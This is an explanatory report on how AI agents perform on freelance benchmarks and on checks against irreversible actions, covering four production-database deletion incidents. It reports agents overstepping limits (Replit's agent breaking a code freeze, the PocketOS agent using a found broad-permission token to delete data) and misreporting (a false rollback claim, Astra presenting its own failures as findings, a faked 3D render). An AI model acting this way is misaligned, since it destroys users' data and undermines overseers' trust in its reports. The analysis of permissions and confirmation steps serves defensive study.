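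*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (July 2026), a smaller survey, shows how hard it is to find qualified respondents. It has 80 valid responses from people who build software-engineering agents, 55 of them recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. The researchers discarded nine other responses because the answers didn't show that the person had built such an agent. Respondents rated statements about challenges and practices on five-point scales, so the survey measures opinions rather than how often agents fail.

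### Freelance projects with a human standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly on freelance platforms. The projects come from fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis, and each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

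Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good an answer to the brief, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
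| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last four figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best result rose from about six projects to about 99 in 13 months. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by one project. The projects Manus completed successfully were also worth less than average, totaling $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

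Better scaffolds account for some of the progress. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the tests of Fable 5, the organisers allowed $150, up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. They also added a critic, a second agent that inspects the work and sends it back until the work passes or the budget runs out. The critic gives feedback on one attempt rather than selecting among candidates. The organisers found that it improved results but don't give a score without it.

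The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would still agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves, and with a success rate of 41% there should be many more close calls.

### Which projects still fail

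In 2025, the evaluators rated 45.6% of the agents' work as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Another 17.6% had corrupted files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed its appearance between views. One piece of work could have several faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

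Fable 5's failures were less obvious. Its model of an engagement ring looked good at first, but the prongs around the stone were crude on closer inspection. The Center for AI Safety discusses three of Fable 5's projects in detail (the ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan with renders) and concludes that a client would have accepted none of them. Fable 5 also still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. Anthropic's table doesn't break down Fable 5.2's score by type of project, so it doesn't show which of these problems remain.

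Success rates didn't fall on projects that had taken professionals longer, and may have risen slightly. METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life both assume that longer tasks are harder, so neither would work well on this mix of projects. An agent can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but fail at a short job that requires careful listening.

The organisers also tried to replace the evaluators with a language-model agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. They set its passing threshold to match the human results on four earlier agents, then tested it on two newer models.

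| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, only 35% of the GPT-5.5 work it passed would be acceptable. An agent that kept trying until this judge approved would therefore probably deliver unacceptable work about two times in three. Iyengar found the same problem with reward models that used a fixed passing score.

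For example, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and render it. The 3D model was malformed, and the attractive picture GPT-5.5 submitted came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice, and current agents are still weak at using such programs. The judge did rank the language models in nearly the right order, but to be a good selector, it would also have to rank several attempts at the same project correctly.

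A high score on the index wouldn't mean that agents can do a freelancer's whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's projects are well defined and self-contained. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but the output for every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. Hong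 (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard in a later test.

### When rejecting the work is too late

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with an acceptable amount of time and money. A client can reject a bad ring design and lose only some time and the price of the attempt, but an agent that deletes a customer database does its damage before anyone can judge the work.

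This changes what best-of-n does. Suppose each attempt has probability q of containing a serious mistake. If the attempts are drafts, a mistake matters only when the selector picks that draft. If every attempt acts on a live system, a mistake in any of them does damage, even in the ones that the selector rejects. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of causing damage (q = 0.01), the chance that at least one of eight attempts does so is 7.7%. Generating more candidates on a live system therefore increases the risk of damage as well as the chance of a good draft.

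Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. A deleted file can be restored only if a copy exists. A backup can't undo sending an email or leaking a password, so only a check beforehand can help.

### Four incidents

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with Replit's coding agent. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which held contact details for executives. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit did not yet automatically separate development databases from production ones.

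The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway and suspected that the agent had either made up this claim or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, in posts that NDTV quotes, promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating the two kinds of database, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode for the agent.

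People disagreed about how serious the failure was. Lemkin accused the agent of inventing data and reports to hide bugs. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article about Masad's side of the story. The article denies that the incident was a catastrophic software failure and warns that users may overestimate coding agents.

A more damaging incident occurred in April 2026, when the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. A single call to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The founder describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane).

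An agent was doing a routine task when its credentials didn't work. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it searched local files, found an access token with broad permissions and used it to delete a storage volume, which Railway's interface allowed without asking for confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later reported that it had recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect.

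Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the AI industry's marketing, but PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Part of the story comes from a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database…”* advises caution about such explanations. The confession is another sampled reply, written after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of what caused the agent to act.

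In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), blames unrestricted permissions and reports that backups restored only part of the data. The title quotes the agent's report, which described the damage accurately, unlike that of Replit's agent.

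In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that the show could not air. Both outlets present the agent's role as an allegation, so the cause is less certain than in the other cases.

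### Would selection have prevented them?

The table gives a rough judgement for each incident. Selection here means choosing each action, not choosing among completed runs.

| Incident | Selection | Narrower permissions | Separate backup | Confirmation by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Perhaps, if the selector enforced the freeze | Yes | Not needed for recovery | Yes |
| PocketOS | Perhaps | Yes | Would have shortened the outage | Probably |
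| Opus 5 database | Unlikely | Yes | Would have saved the rest of the data | Only if the request named the live database |
| TV season | Unclear | Yes, if the agent could only read the files | Yes | Probably |

At PocketOS, a selector would have had good chances to intervene when the agent looked for another token and when it proposed the deletion. But the selector might have lacked the information that the volume held production data and backups. A selector that rewards progress could even have chosen the deletion, since it seemed to solve the credential problem.

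The Opus 5 case is harder for a selector because the agent was mistaken about which database it was using. If the history suggests that the database is a test copy, every candidate may be based on that belief, and so may the selector's choice. For example, if all eight candidates are ways to reset the database and it is actually live, the selector has no correct option to choose.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* found no significant change in risky actions from selection, so there is also little experimental reason to rely on selection to reduce them.

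Choosing among completed runs could have prevented all four incidents if each run had worked on its own copy. But the copy would have protected the data, so a single run on a copy would have been just as safe until someone applied its result to the live system.

Narrow permissions are the most dependable check because they work even when the agent, the selector and the user are all wrong about the situation. An agent that can't write to the production database can't delete it, even if it fails to account for a code freeze. But it also can't make legitimate changes there.

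Confirmation depends on the person's attention, so it makes sense to ask for it only when an action could do serious harm. Suppose one such action in 1,000 is a mistake, each mistake costs $50,000, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. Each review then prevents an average loss of $45, which justifies a few minutes of someone's time. If a mistake costs $20 to fix, the same review prevents an average loss of less than two cents. Asking about every small edit would waste time and probably teach people to approve requests without reading them.

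The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already use several of these checks. One agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers. It can read the production system but not change it, and it works through a restricted interface that hides the system's details. Another agent has only the permissions of the person using it. Some agents with write access work in an isolated environment first, where fixed rules check the changes before they reach production. Agents that serve customers often need a person's approval at critical steps.

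### Incidents without a denominator

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because nobody has published how many times agents worked on live databases without deleting them. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if those cases came from ten million runs, and about one in five million if they came from a billion. The true rate could be much higher than any estimate based on reported cases, since many companies presumably don't disclose their accidents.

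The cases that become public aren't typical either. Dramatic losses attract coverage, as in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about an alleged deletion by Claude Code. An agent that slowly enters wrong prices for a month may do more harm and get no coverage. A deletion that a confirmation step prevented isn't news, so incident reports can show which checks were missing but not how often checks work.

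Many reports of an incident can also come from one witness. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relies on Crane's post, as do the other accounts of the PocketOS deletion. Reports aren't always updated with later corrections. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" in an AI-generated summary, although Railway later reported a recovery.

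Almost everyone who describes an incident has something to protect or sell. Replit had customers to reassure, and Crane faced PocketOS customers who wanted to know whose fault the outage was. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents. The companies that run agents for many customers could best supply the missing denominator, because they could count how often their agents attempt a destructive action, how often a check stops it and how often someone has to restore the data.
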